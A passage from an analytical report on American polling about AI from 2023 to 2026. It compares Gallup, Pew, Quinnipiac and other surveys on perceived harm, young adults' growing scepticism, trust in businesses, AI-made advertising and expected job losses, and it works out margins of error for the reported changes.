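Two later YouGov polls differ in a way that could be mistaken for a change in opinion. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans polled from 9 to 11 May 2026 thought AI was moving too fast. Less than a month later, YouGov (2026) found 65%. The percentages for the three answers add up to 100% in the earlier poll but only 88% in the later one, so about 12% of people in the later poll must have said something else or been unsure. Among people who gave one of the three answers, the "too fast" share was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second.

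### Whether opinion has worsened since 2025

Comparisons over time avoid most of these problems when a pollster keeps its wording and method the same. Quinnipiac University kept both the same, and its results suggest that attitudes to AI really did worsen. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its telephone poll of 1,562 adults from 3 to 7 April 2025, found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 38% expected more good than harm. By March 2026, the share expecting more harm had risen 11 points.

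The 2025 poll's published margin of error, ±2.5 points, is the margin for a simple random sample of that size, so it seems to leave out the design effect. If the design effect was about 1.6, as in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, the 2025 margin would be ±3.1 points and the margin on the change would be about ±4.5 points. The 11-point rise is well beyond that.

Some of the rise came from people who would previously have given no opinion, as the share giving no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, which could be due to chance. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 62%, an increase of eight points, plus or minus about five. Quinnipiac also found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

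A poll of registered voters suggests that the change began in 2025. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. The split was 48% to 28% in July 2025 and 41% to 40% that December. The poll excludes adults who are not registered to vote, and its published margin of error of ±3.1 points does not account for weighting. Even so, the 12-point rise in "bad" between July and December would exceed sampling error if the July poll also had about 1,000 respondents and the design effect was as large as Bentley-Gallup's.

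The decline doesn't seem to have continued through 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, almost the same as in March. The negative share in Annenberg's survey fell by 2.4 points between its two waves, a change also small enough to be due to chance.

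Annenberg's evidence is unusually good on this point because 1,241 people took part in both waves. Comparing each person's two answers removes the chance differences that come from interviewing different people. The negative share in this group fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by 12.5 points in the same group, so the survey could detect a large change. But Annenberg didn't ask the question in 2025, so its data can't show whether opinion was more favourable then.

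If Quinnipiac and Annenberg are right, most of the rise in Bentley-Gallup's harm share probably happened before spring 2026. Gallup asks its question only once a year, so its results cannot show when opinion shifted between May 2025 and May 2026.

Pew's results are the strongest evidence against a general worsening. Its question offers the same three answers every year.

| How increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, % | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
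|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. The two-point rise in 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance. Roser contrasts Pew's 2026 ratio of more than five to one with about two to one in 2021, but the ratio had already passed five to one in 2023. The 2021 question described AI as "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so the 2021 figure is not perfectly comparable with the later ones.

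Pew also found almost none of the improvement that Bentley-Gallup found in 2024. The share of Bentley-Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points that year, while the share of Pew respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because Bentley-Gallup's low figure appeared in two large waves.

The two questions may measure different things. Pew asks how people feel about AI spreading through daily life, and Bentley-Gallup asks them to judge its effects. Someone who sees new uses for AI might decide that it does as much good as harm but be no less worried about it. Later bad experiences could reverse that judgement without changing the worry. Yearly changes to the rest of Bentley-Gallup's questionnaire could also have affected the answers to its question.

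The other polls add little on this point. The figures from ABC News and AP-NORC have no earlier results to compare them with. YouGov changed its question between August 2025 and March 2026, so its results do not show a trend. In August, 36% said that AI's drawbacks for society outweigh its benefits, and in March, 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society (YouGov, 2026).

Judging by these polls, more Americans probably expect AI to do harm than did in early 2025. Quinnipiac and Gallup independently found large rises, one by telephone and the other online. The polls don't show that Americans in general became more worried about AI over the same period. Pew's national figure for concern held steady, although concern rose by eight points among adults under 30 and fell by five among those aged 50 to 64.

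## Adults under 30

In May 2026, 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said that AI does more harm than good. The share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Gallup calls the 11-point rise since 2025 the largest in any age group. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell further among under-30s than in the country as a whole. Two-thirds of under-30s have a negative view of businesses using AI to make advertisements.

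Young adults began to turn against AI before the rest of the country did. The share of them who said AI does more harm than good fell three points between 2023 and 2024, then rose nine points between 2024 and 2025, while the national figure stayed at 31% in that second year. Bentley-Gallup noted in 2025 that they were already the age group most likely to hold this view. Gallup's phrase "two years of improving attitudes" therefore doesn't fit young adults' views of harm.

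Adults under 30 were more negative than older adults on some questions, but less concerned about AI helping students with homework or studying. In the 2025 wave, 56% of under-30s were concerned about this, compared with 65% to 78% in the older age groups.

### Opposite movements behind similar totals

Under-30s make up about a fifth of US adults, so the harm share among everyone aged 30 or over follows from the published figures:

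older share = (national share − 0.2 × under-30 share) / 0.8

For 2023 this gives (40 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8, or 42.5%.

| AI does more harm than good, % | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| Adults aged 30 and over (calculated) | 42.5 | 32 | 30 | 37 |
| All adults | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |

The calculated figures could be off by almost a point because Gallup rounds its percentages. Using a population share of 19% or 21% instead of 20% changes the results by about 0.2 points at most.

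In 2023, adults under 30 were about 12 points less likely than older adults to say AI does more harm than good, but by 2026 they were ten points more likely to say so. The national share was similar in both years, at 40% and 39%, because a rise of 17 points among under-30s was offset by a fall of more than five points among older adults. The rise added 3.4 points to the national share, and the fall subtracted 4.4.

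The 2025 report correctly attributes the fall in the national harm share since 2023 to adults over 30, but wrongly says that they "remain less worried than younger Americans". In 2023, adults over 30 were considerably more worried than younger Americans.

Adults under 30 account for only 2.2 points of the latest eight-point national rise in the share saying AI does more harm than good. Their own share rose by 11 points, but they make up a fifth of adults. The other 5.8 points came from people aged 30 and over, whose share rose by about seven points. If the under-30 share had stayed at its 2025 level, the national figure would still have reached about 37%.

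### Why turnover cannot explain the rise

The under-30 group changes every year as some people turn 18 and others turn 30. It covers 12 birth years, one of which is new in each wave. The newcomers might have held more negative opinions, which would have made the group more negative on average even if nobody in it had changed their mind.

That can't have happened on the scale needed. If the other 11 birth years kept their opinions, the change in the group's harm share would be

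change = (share among those who joined − share among those who left) / 12

Even if everyone who joined the age group saw more harm than good and nobody who left it did, the share would rise by only 100 / 12, or 8.3 points. A 20-point gap between those joining and those leaving, which would be large, would raise the share by 1.7 points.

Three of the 12 birth years in the under-30 group changed between 2023 and 2026. Turnover alone could therefore explain the 17-point rise only if the newcomers were 68 points more negative than the people they replaced.

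Most adults under 30 in 2026 were already in this age group in 2024, when 27% of the group said AI did more harm than good. Unless the rise since then is a sampling accident, many young adults changed their minds, so the rise is not due to a new, more sceptical generation. Because these opinions changed so much in two years, they may also change back.

### Trust in businesses

The share of adults under 30 who trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share who trust them "not at all" rose from 29% to 41%. By subtraction, the share answering "not much" went from 41% to 39%. People did not necessarily move straight from trust to none, since some could have moved from "some" to "not much" while a similar number moved from "not much" to "not at all".

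Bentley University reports that 79% of adults under 30 don't trust businesses with AI, the highest share of any age group. Gallup reports that 20% do, which implies 80% don't, and rounding probably explains the difference. Trust among adults under 30 fell ten points, compared with six among Republicans, so Gallup's statement that Republicans showed the largest decline is true only among political groups.

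The age gap in trust is new. In 2025, 30% of under-30s trusted businesses on AI, compared with 31% of Americans overall, although under-30s already thought less of business in general. In that year's Bentley-Gallup survey, 56% of them said businesses have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 68% of adults over 45, and 19% said businesses have a positive impact on the environment, compared with 30% of people aged 60 and over.

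Adults under 30 account for much more of the national change in trust than of the change in the harm share. Trust fell ten points among them, which accounts for two of the four points by which it fell nationally. Among adults 30 and over, trust slipped from about 31% to 29%, well within the margin of error of about four points. If Harici's national figure is right, the share of these older adults with no trust at all stayed at about 28%. The national fall in trust, which only just exceeded its margin of error, may therefore have been mostly among the young.

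### Advertisements made with AI

In 2026 the survey asked, "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?" The five possible answers ran from "very positive" to "very negative", with "neither" in the middle. Among all adults, 49% gave a negative answer, 19% gave a positive one and 32% chose "neither".

| Age | Negative view of businesses using AI to create ads, % |
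|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 66 |
| 30 to 44 | 51 |
| 45 to 59 | 38 |
| 60 and over | 46 |

Disapproval is about 21 points higher among adults under 30 than among older adults, the widest gap of the three AI topics here. It is lowest among people aged 45 to 59 and closer to the national average among those over 60. In 2026, under-30s were also ten points more negative than older adults on harm and about nine points less trusting of businesses.

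Party does not explain the gap. Young adults lean Democratic, and Democrats are the most negative political group at 59%. But even if all adults under 30 were Democrats with that party's average views, only 59% would be negative, compared with the 66% Gallup found.

Three in four adults (75%) find it acceptable for a company's employees to brainstorm ideas or make early drafts with AI, provided the company clearly discloses it. A smaller majority (53%) accept AI for the final text, images or videos. Using AI to create people or voices is unacceptable to 62% of adults, and to 73% of those under 30, even with clear disclosure. Adults under 30 are less accepting than older adults of all three uses.

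Noah Giansiracusa, a Bentley mathematician, suggests that people want advertising to be "authentic and human-to-human". The results fit that idea, because approval drops most sharply when AI replaces a human face or voice. Political differences also narrow for these uses. Republicans are more open than others to AI in finished advertisements, although fewer than three in ten view AI advertising positively. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents reject AI-made people and voices.

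More than half of adults accept AI in finished advertisements, but only about one in five feel positive about AI advertising. Approval was probably also higher because the question said the use of AI would be disclosed, which businesses don't always do.

In the previous 30 days, 79% of respondents had seen advertisements in which they thought a business had used AI. They may have been wrong about some of these, and they will have missed other AI advertisements that were convincing enough. Gallup reports these results only for 2026, so they can't show whether young people's dislike of AI advertising is growing.

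### How uncertain the figures are

These results for under-30s have wide margins of error. Neither Gallup's article on the 2026 results nor the 2025 report gives the number of under-30s who took part. A fifth of the sample would be about 600 people in 2025 and 650 in 2026, but the real numbers could well be lower, since young members leave the panel at higher rates.

With 500 under-30s in each wave and a design effect of 2.5, the margin on the rise from 36% to 47% is

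1.96 × √(2.5 × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 500)

which is 9.6 points. With 300 in each wave it is 12.4 points, and the 11-point rise would no longer be statistically significant. The dividing line is about 380 people per wave.

| Change among under-30s | Points | Margin with 500 per wave | Margin with 300 per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good, 2025 to 2026 | +11 | ±9.6 | ±12.4 |
| More harm than good, 2024 to 2026 | +20 | ±9.3 | ±12.0 |
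| More harm than good, 2023 to 2026 | +17 | ±9.4 | ±12.1 |
| Trust "some" or "a lot", 2025 to 2026 | −10 | ±8.4 | ±10.9 |
| Trust "not at all", 2025 to 2026 | +12 | ±9.3 | ±12.0 |

Comparisons over several years are much more reliable than one-year changes. The share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good is clearly higher than in 2023 or 2024, even with the smaller sample, but how much of the increase happened in the last year is less certain. The 21-point gap in views of advertising also exceeds its margin of error of about seven to nine points, whichever sample is used.

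Gallup states that the rise was largest among the youngest adults, which is true of the sample but may not be true of the population. The rise was 11 points among adults under 30 and about seven among older adults, and the margin of error for that four-point difference is more than ten points. The contrast is much stronger over the whole period since 2023. The two groups moved in opposite directions, and their changes differed by more than 22 points, with a margin of error of about ten.

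Agreement between the harm and trust results adds less confidence than it seems to, because the same young people answered both questions. If the 2026 sample happened to contain too many pessimists, both results would be too negative. Surveying a different sample of young adults would be a better check.

### Pew's results by age

Pew Research Center recruits its own panel, so its figures on concern about AI come from a separate sample.

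| More concerned than excited, % | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew's and Bentley-Gallup's figures for adults under 30 changed similarly from 2023 to 2026, even though the two surveys show different national trends. Both figures fell by three points in 2024. Pew's then rose by eight points in 2025 and another eight in 2026, while Bentley-Gallup's rose by nine and then 11.

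Pew's one-year rise of eight points could by itself be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about ±8.7 points if each round had 500 respondents under 30 and a design effect of 2. The two surveys together are more convincing. If young people's opinions had not changed, the average of the two measured rises would usually be within about 6.5 points of zero, but it was 9.5. This test is rough because the questions differ and the subgroup sizes are assumed, but chance alone is unlikely to produce rises this large in two independent samples.

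Pew also supports the finding that older people have become less concerned about AI since 2023. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. In 2023, concern rose with each age group, from 42% among the youngest to 61% among the oldest. That pattern has disappeared, which explains how the national figure stayed at 52% while young people became much more worried.

The share of adults under 30 who are more excited than concerned about AI also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. That is still higher than the 4% among people aged 65 and over.

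Pew found slightly more concern among over-65s (59%) than among under-30s, although the gap is too small to be sure of. It describes under-30s as "now on par" with over-65s and with people in their 30s and 40s.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports that adults under 30 were the most negative age group about AI's future effects in Pew's February survey. Among under-30s, 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 38% of those aged 50 to 64 and 35% of those over 65. Under-30s were also more likely to expect a negative impact on themselves (37%, compared with 28% to 30% of the older groups).

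Part of the gap arises because older people are more often unsure. Among over-65s, 21% said they didn't know what impact AI would have on society, compared with 8% of under-30s. Without these people, the negative shares would be 52% among under-30s and 44% among over-65s, which narrows the gap from 13 points to eight. Bentley-Gallup's results may be affected in a similar way if unsure older people choose the middle option. That could exaggerate the age gap in any one year, but it probably doesn't explain why the gap has reversed since 2023.

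Young adults are also more likely than older adults to expect AI to damage human abilities. *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites a survey in which 61% of young adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 58% said the same of people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Both figures are roughly 20 points higher than among over-65s.

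### The Walton-GSV-Gallup study

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a larger study of young people, found a similar change in mood. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026 and compared their answers with those from a year earlier. The Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education projects, and GSV Ventures, an education investor, commissioned the survey.

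| AI makes me feel…, % who agree | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36 | 22 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 |
| Anxious | 41 | 42 |

The margin of error for the full 2026 sample is ±3.6 points. If the 2025 margin was about the same, the changes in excitement, hope and anger are all well beyond chance, with margins of four to five points each. Anxiety barely changed. Curiosity was the most common of the five feelings in 2026, at 49%.

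The closest match to the Bentley-Gallup question is one asked of young people with jobs. In 2026, 48% of them said that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. Another 37% saw the two as equal and 15% saw greater benefits. The share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good also rose 11 points, and the two shares start and end within a point of each other. The questions differ, so the close match is partly luck.

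The Walton-GSV-Gallup study is weaker confirmation than Pew's because it and the Bentley-Gallup survey both draw on the Gallup Panel. The Walton-GSV-Gallup sample included 877 panel members aged 18 to 29, and Gallup reached the other 695 respondents, aged 14 to 18, through parents on the panel. If the panel has lost its more optimistic young members, both studies will overstate the change.

The study helps estimate the missing margins of error for under-30s in the Bentley-Gallup survey. For the 916 respondents no longer in school, most of them adults, Gallup gives a margin of ±4.6 points, which implies a design effect of about 2 instead of 2.5. With a design effect of 2, the 11-point rise would be statistically significant if each wave included a little over 300 under-30s.

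The youngest respondents seem less negative than the older ones. Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, says in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest. The 74, an education news site partly funded by the Walton Family Foundation, reports in *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) that 83% of adults in the study and 74% of school students thought it very or somewhat likely that AI tools designed to complete tasks faster would make learning harder in the future. Because the study includes teenagers, its results are probably less negative than results for adults under 30 alone would be.

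### Use without enthusiasm

Young people still use AI. In the Walton-GSV-Gallup study, 22% said they use it daily, 29% weekly and 19% never. The Walton Family Foundation (2026) reports that the share using it at least weekly rose four points in a year, to 51%. The rise is within the margin of error, and Gallup calls the two years' figures statistically similar.

Feelings differ enormously between users and non-users.

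| 2026, % who agree | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69 | 28 |
| Excited | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 38 | 2 |
| Anxious | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 18 | 59 |

Use hardly changed, so a shift from users to non-users can't explain the change in mood. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11. The report found that anger among daily users was statistically similar to the year before, although Hrynowski told The 74 that heavy users are angrier than before.

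Young adults have also become less confident in what AI can do for them. The share who agree that AI helps them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, the share who say it speeds up learning fell from 53% to 46%, and the share who expect it to help them come up with new ideas fell from 42% in 2025 to 31%. Among young workers, 69% said they would have more trust in work done without AI, and 28% in work done with its help.

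Many still think they will need AI skills. In the same study, 52% of school students said they will have to know how to use AI in college or other classes after high school, up from 47%. Just Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026) reports that in an August poll of 1,007 people aged 18 to 25, 65% said skill with AI tools will matter more to employers in five years.

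### Other polls of young people

Two polls from the summer of 2026 by Generation Lab, a company that surveys young people, had contrasting results. The first asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine AI business leaders to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of them, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. This is close to the 79% of under-30s in the Bentley-Gallup survey who don't trust businesses with AI, even though Generation Lab asked about named people rather than businesses in general. TechRadar's article gives no earlier results, so the poll doesn't support the word "increasingly" in the title.

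Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that young people have turned against AI. It surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 between 29 July and 4 August, and 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

That result is compatible with a large rise in negative views. The 71% includes people who were uncomfortable a year ago and still are, and up to 29% may have become less comfortable. If nobody moved the other way, only 11 in every 100 under-30s need to have changed their answer for the harm share to rise by 11 points. Axios doesn't separate people who became more comfortable from those who stayed the same, so its figure can't be used to tell whether comfort rose or fell overall. People can also misremember their past opinions, a problem that surveys avoid by asking the same question each year.

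Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) suggests that young and older people have much the same worries about AI. Yale undergraduates run the poll, which surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Both the young voters and the full sample put AI-made misinformation and a loss of independent thinking at the top of their list of risks. Young voters were far more concerned about AI's effect on the environment, but put less emphasis on cyberattacks, the displacement of blue-collar workers and superintelligent AI.

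Young voters were also the most likely to use AI. Only 19% said they had never interacted with it, compared with 41% of voters aged 65 and over. The poll understates the margin of error for its young sample at ±2.0 points, since even a simple random sample of 2,008 would have a margin of ±2.2, but the 22-point gap in use is far larger than either margin.

AI was a low priority for voters when Yale's pollsters asked them to choose between pairs of issues. Voters of all ages picked AI 24% of the time and the cost of living 84% of the time. Young voters had the same top four priorities as everyone else, with housing as a fifth. So a large share of young adults can think AI does more harm than good without seeing it as one of the main problems in their lives.

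Adults under 30 are pessimistic about much besides AI. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* of autumn 2025, 13% of people aged 18 to 29 thought the country was heading in the right direction. A year later the figure was 9%, the lowest in the poll's history (Peck and Talev, 2026, *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*). In that later poll of 2,024 young adults, 69% were more fearful than hopeful about America's future and 26% were more hopeful. For the first time, more expected to be worse off than their parents (27%) than better off (25%), although the difference is within the margin of error.

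## Expectations of job losses

In May 2026, 79% of US adults expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the country over the next 10 years, up from 73% a year earlier. This is the highest share in any of the survey's four waves, whereas the share who see AI as harmful only returned to its 2023 level.

| Effect of AI on the number of US jobs, % | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
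| Reduce it | 75 | 75 | 73 | 79 |
| No impact | 19 | – | 17–19 (calculated) | 15 (calculated) |
| Increase it | 6 | – | 8–10 (calculated) | 6 |

The 6% for 2026 comes from Semafor, and the 15% is the remainder. For 2025, Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) gives the share expecting more jobs only by age. It was 14% among under-30s and between 6% and 9% in the older groups. Under-30s are about a fifth of adults, so the national share must have been between 8% and 10%.

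The six-point rise since 2025 (margin of error ±3.3 points) is larger than chance would explain. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would appear about once in 2,500 tries. Because of rounding, the actual rise could be as small as five points, but that is still well outside the margin. An unusually low result in 2025 can't explain the rise either, because the 2026 figure is also 4.7 points (±2.5) above the average of the three earlier waves.

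Americans' expectations about jobs have changed much less than their views on whether AI is harmful overall. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share expecting it to cause job losses stayed at 75%. Many people evidently came to view AI more favorably that year without becoming more hopeful about employment.

### Results by age

The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026 among under-30s, and from 75% to 84% among people aged 45 to 59. The table's 2023 figure for under-30s is approximate because Bentley-Gallup gave it as "two-thirds".

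| AI will reduce the number of US jobs, % | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 67 | 62 | 75 |
| Adults aged 45 to 59 | 79 | 75 | 84 |
| Adults aged 30 and over (calculated) | 77 | 76 | 80 |
| All adults | 75 | 73 | 79 |

The 13-point rise among under-30s is better supported than the 11-point rise in their harm share. Assuming a design effect of 2.5, the margin of error on the change is ±9.0 points if each wave included 500 under-30s and ±11.6 if each included 300, and the rise exceeds both margins. The nine-point rise among people aged 45 to 59 also exceeds its margin, which is about ±6.6 points if each wave included 700 of them.

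Gallup says worry rose most among people at "earlier and more advanced stages of their careers". "More advanced" fits people aged 45 to 59 but probably not those over 60. If the 45-to-59 group makes up a little under a quarter of adults, the share expecting job losses rose by only about two points among everyone else over 30.

About two-thirds of under-30s expected job losses in 2023. That share then fell slightly before rising sharply, leaving it about eight points above its 2023 level.

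Under-30s are the most negative age group on harm and trust, but on jobs they are now only about as negative as older adults. In 2025 they were 14 points less likely than older adults to expect job losses. By 2026 the gap had narrowed to five points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Gallup's article lists jobs alongside harm and trust as measures on which young adults have become more sceptical. That describes the change correctly, but readers could easily take it to mean that under-30s are now more likely than older adults to expect job losses.

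The share of under-30s expecting AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14% to 5%. This 9-point drop exceeds the margin of error of ±5.7 points with 500 respondents per wave. Under-30s are now about as unlikely as other adults to expect an increase. The only remaining difference may be in the share expecting no impact, which by subtraction is 20% among under-30s and 15% among all adults.

Under-30s therefore can't be judging AI more harshly overall simply because they expect more job losses than other people do. They may still care more about the losses they expect, since most of their working lives are ahead of them. Marco Marabelli, who teaches information systems at Bentley, says on Bentley University's page for the 2026 report that students and young professionals fear their future depends on how far companies use AI instead of people. The jobs question covers only the national total,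 so it can't show whether young people worry more about their own prospects.

### Education

In 2023, 80% of adults without a bachelor's degree expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 68% of those with one. The 12-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, since more than 5,000 people responded that year. Gallup's article on the 2026 results doesn't repeat the comparison.

Other polls suggest the gap has since closed or reversed. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of adults with a four-year degree and 68% of those without one expected AI to reduce job opportunities. A May poll by CBS News (2026), which splits only white respondents by education, found 73% among graduates and 66% among non-graduates. Neither difference is much larger than its margin of error, and the questions differ from Bentley-Gallup's. But if non-graduates were still 12 points more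 pessimistic, two polls in a row would be unlikely to show the opposite.

An older Gallup series on whether workers worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete shows a similar shift. Between 2021 and 2023, the share who worried rose from 8% to 20% among college graduates and stayed at about 24% among other workers. ChatGPT came out between the two polls, and it can do many of the writing and analysis tasks that graduates do at work.

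### Why other polls rank the ages differently

In each of four national polls in the first half of 2026, most adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Young people were more pessimistic than everyone else in some of the polls and less pessimistic in others.

| Poll, 2026 | Period in the question | All adults, % expecting fewer jobs | Under-30s, % | Most pessimistic age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
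| Bentley-Gallup, May | 10 years | 79 | 75 | 45 to 59 (84%), among published groups |
| Pew Research Center, June | 20 years | 71 | 73 | 30 to 49 (74%) |
| CBS News, May | None | 65 | 57 | 45 to 64 (70%) |
| Quinnipiac University, March | None | 70 | 81 | Gen Z (81%) |

Differences in age bands explain little of the disagreement about young adults, because Quinnipiac's Gen Z group, born from 1997 to 2008, matches the 18-to-29-year-olds of 2026 almost exactly. The bands matter more for middle-aged adults. If pessimism peaks between 45 and 59, as it seems to in the Bentley-Gallup survey, Pew's dividing line at 50 would split the peak between two groups and make it look smaller.

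The polls also have different neutral answers. Someone who expects AI to eliminate a small number of jobs has to answer "reduce" in the Bentley-Gallup survey, because the neutral answer is "no impact". The same person could reasonably choose Quinnipiac's neutral answer, which is that AI will not make "much of a difference".

This may help explain why Quinnipiac and Bentley-Gallup differ mostly on older adults. The 81% and 75% among young people are within sampling error of each other. Among older adults, the figures work out to about 67% in the Quinnipiac poll and 80% in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

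Quinnipiac also asked about "job opportunities for people" instead of the total number of jobs. An employer that stops hiring reduces opportunities without dismissing anyone. People looking for a first job feel this immediately, while people with established careers may hardly notice, so the wording could raise the figure for young adults in particular.

The jobs question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) had a "not sure" answer, which 14% chose. Among people who gave one of the other three answers, 83% expected fewer jobs, slightly above Bentley-Gallup's 79%. The "not sure" answer may also explain why over-65s look less pessimistic in Pew's results, with 63% expecting fewer jobs. If over-65s and under-30s were as often unsure about jobs as they were about AI's effect on society in Pew's February survey, about 80% of over-65s and 79% of under-30s with an opinion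 expected fewer jobs.

Asking about a longer period could make people either more or less likely to expect fewer jobs. A person who expects a wave of layoffs followed by a recovery might answer "fewer" for the next 10 years and "not much difference" for the next 20. Another might expect AI to take decades to replace many workers. The Quinnipiac and CBS questions don't specify a period, so each respondent has to assume one. None of these polls asked the same people about two different periods, so the size of this effect is unknown.

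In the CBS poll, 18% of respondents expected AI to increase the number of jobs, compared with 5% to 7% in the other three polls. Among under-30s the figure was 21%, four times the share in the Bentley-Gallup survey, which finished two days before the CBS poll began. YouGov conducted the CBS poll with its opt-in panel, and careless answers in opt-in polls tend to inflate estimates of rare opinions. But carelessness can't explain the whole difference, because more than two-fifths of respondents would have had to pick one of the three answers at random to lift the figure from 6% to 18%.

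CBS and Quinnipiac both explain their results by young people's familiarity with AI, though their results are opposite. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that younger people may be less likely to foresee job losses because they know AI better. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, observes in its release that young people are both the most familiar with AI tools and the least optimistic about the labour market. Familiarity can't be a good general explanation if it accounts equally well for opposite findings.

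Political differences are more consistent than age differences. In the Quinnipiac poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected fewer opportunities. In the CBS poll, 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected fewer jobs.

Pessimism has grown in all three polls with earlier results. Quinnipiac's national figure rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and this 14-point rise is more than three times the likely margin of error on the change. Pew's rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71%. Among under-30s, Pew found a rise from 61% to 73%, close to Bentley-Gallup's rise from 62% to 75%. Pew describes young adults as now just as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, and Bentley-Gallup found roughly the same. Two independent panels therefore support the claim that young adults have caught up with older adults, but only Quinnipiac's poll supports the stronger claim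 that young adults are now more likely to expect job losses.

### Fears for one's own job

Far fewer people expect to lose their own job to AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025, and 48% were not concerned at all. If both polls reached about 800 workers, the margin of error on that nine-point rise is a little over five points.

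| Quinnipiac University, March 2026, % | Expect fewer job opportunities | Employed and concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 81 | 26 |
| Millennials | 71 | 34 |
| Gen X | 67 | 25 |
| Baby boomers | 66 | 35 |
| White-collar workers | 71 | 32 |
| Blue-collar workers | 73 | 22 |

Gen Z is the most pessimistic generation about jobs in the country, but Gen Z workers are no more concerned about their own jobs than older workers are. The differences between generations in the last column are uncertain because each group may include only about 150 workers, which would give a margin of error of about nine points. The gap between the two columns is much larger than this margin in every generation.

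Gallup's measures show a similar level of personal worry. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure was 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023). The latest result probably comes from the August telephone poll described in Gallup (2026), which included only 507 people with jobs. With so few workers, the margin of error on the yearly change would be about seven points, so the rise would be of borderline statistical significance by itself, though it is more convincing alongside the rise Quinnipiac found.

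*Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports on a much larger Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February. Of these, 18% thought AI or automation was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% in organisations that had adopted AI. The overall share had been 15% in the previous two years, according to Gallup's *Global Employee Engagement Continues Decline* (2026), which also found shares of 31% or 32% in finance, insurance and technology. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) puts the share answering "very likely" at 3% to 4% in most survey waves since 2023. In 2025, half of employees answered "not at all likely", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

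The 18% is lower than the 27% and 30% partly because people can worry about things they think are unlikely. A worker who thinks they have a one-in-five chance of losing their job might call that unlikely and still be quite concerned.

### Why national and personal fears differ

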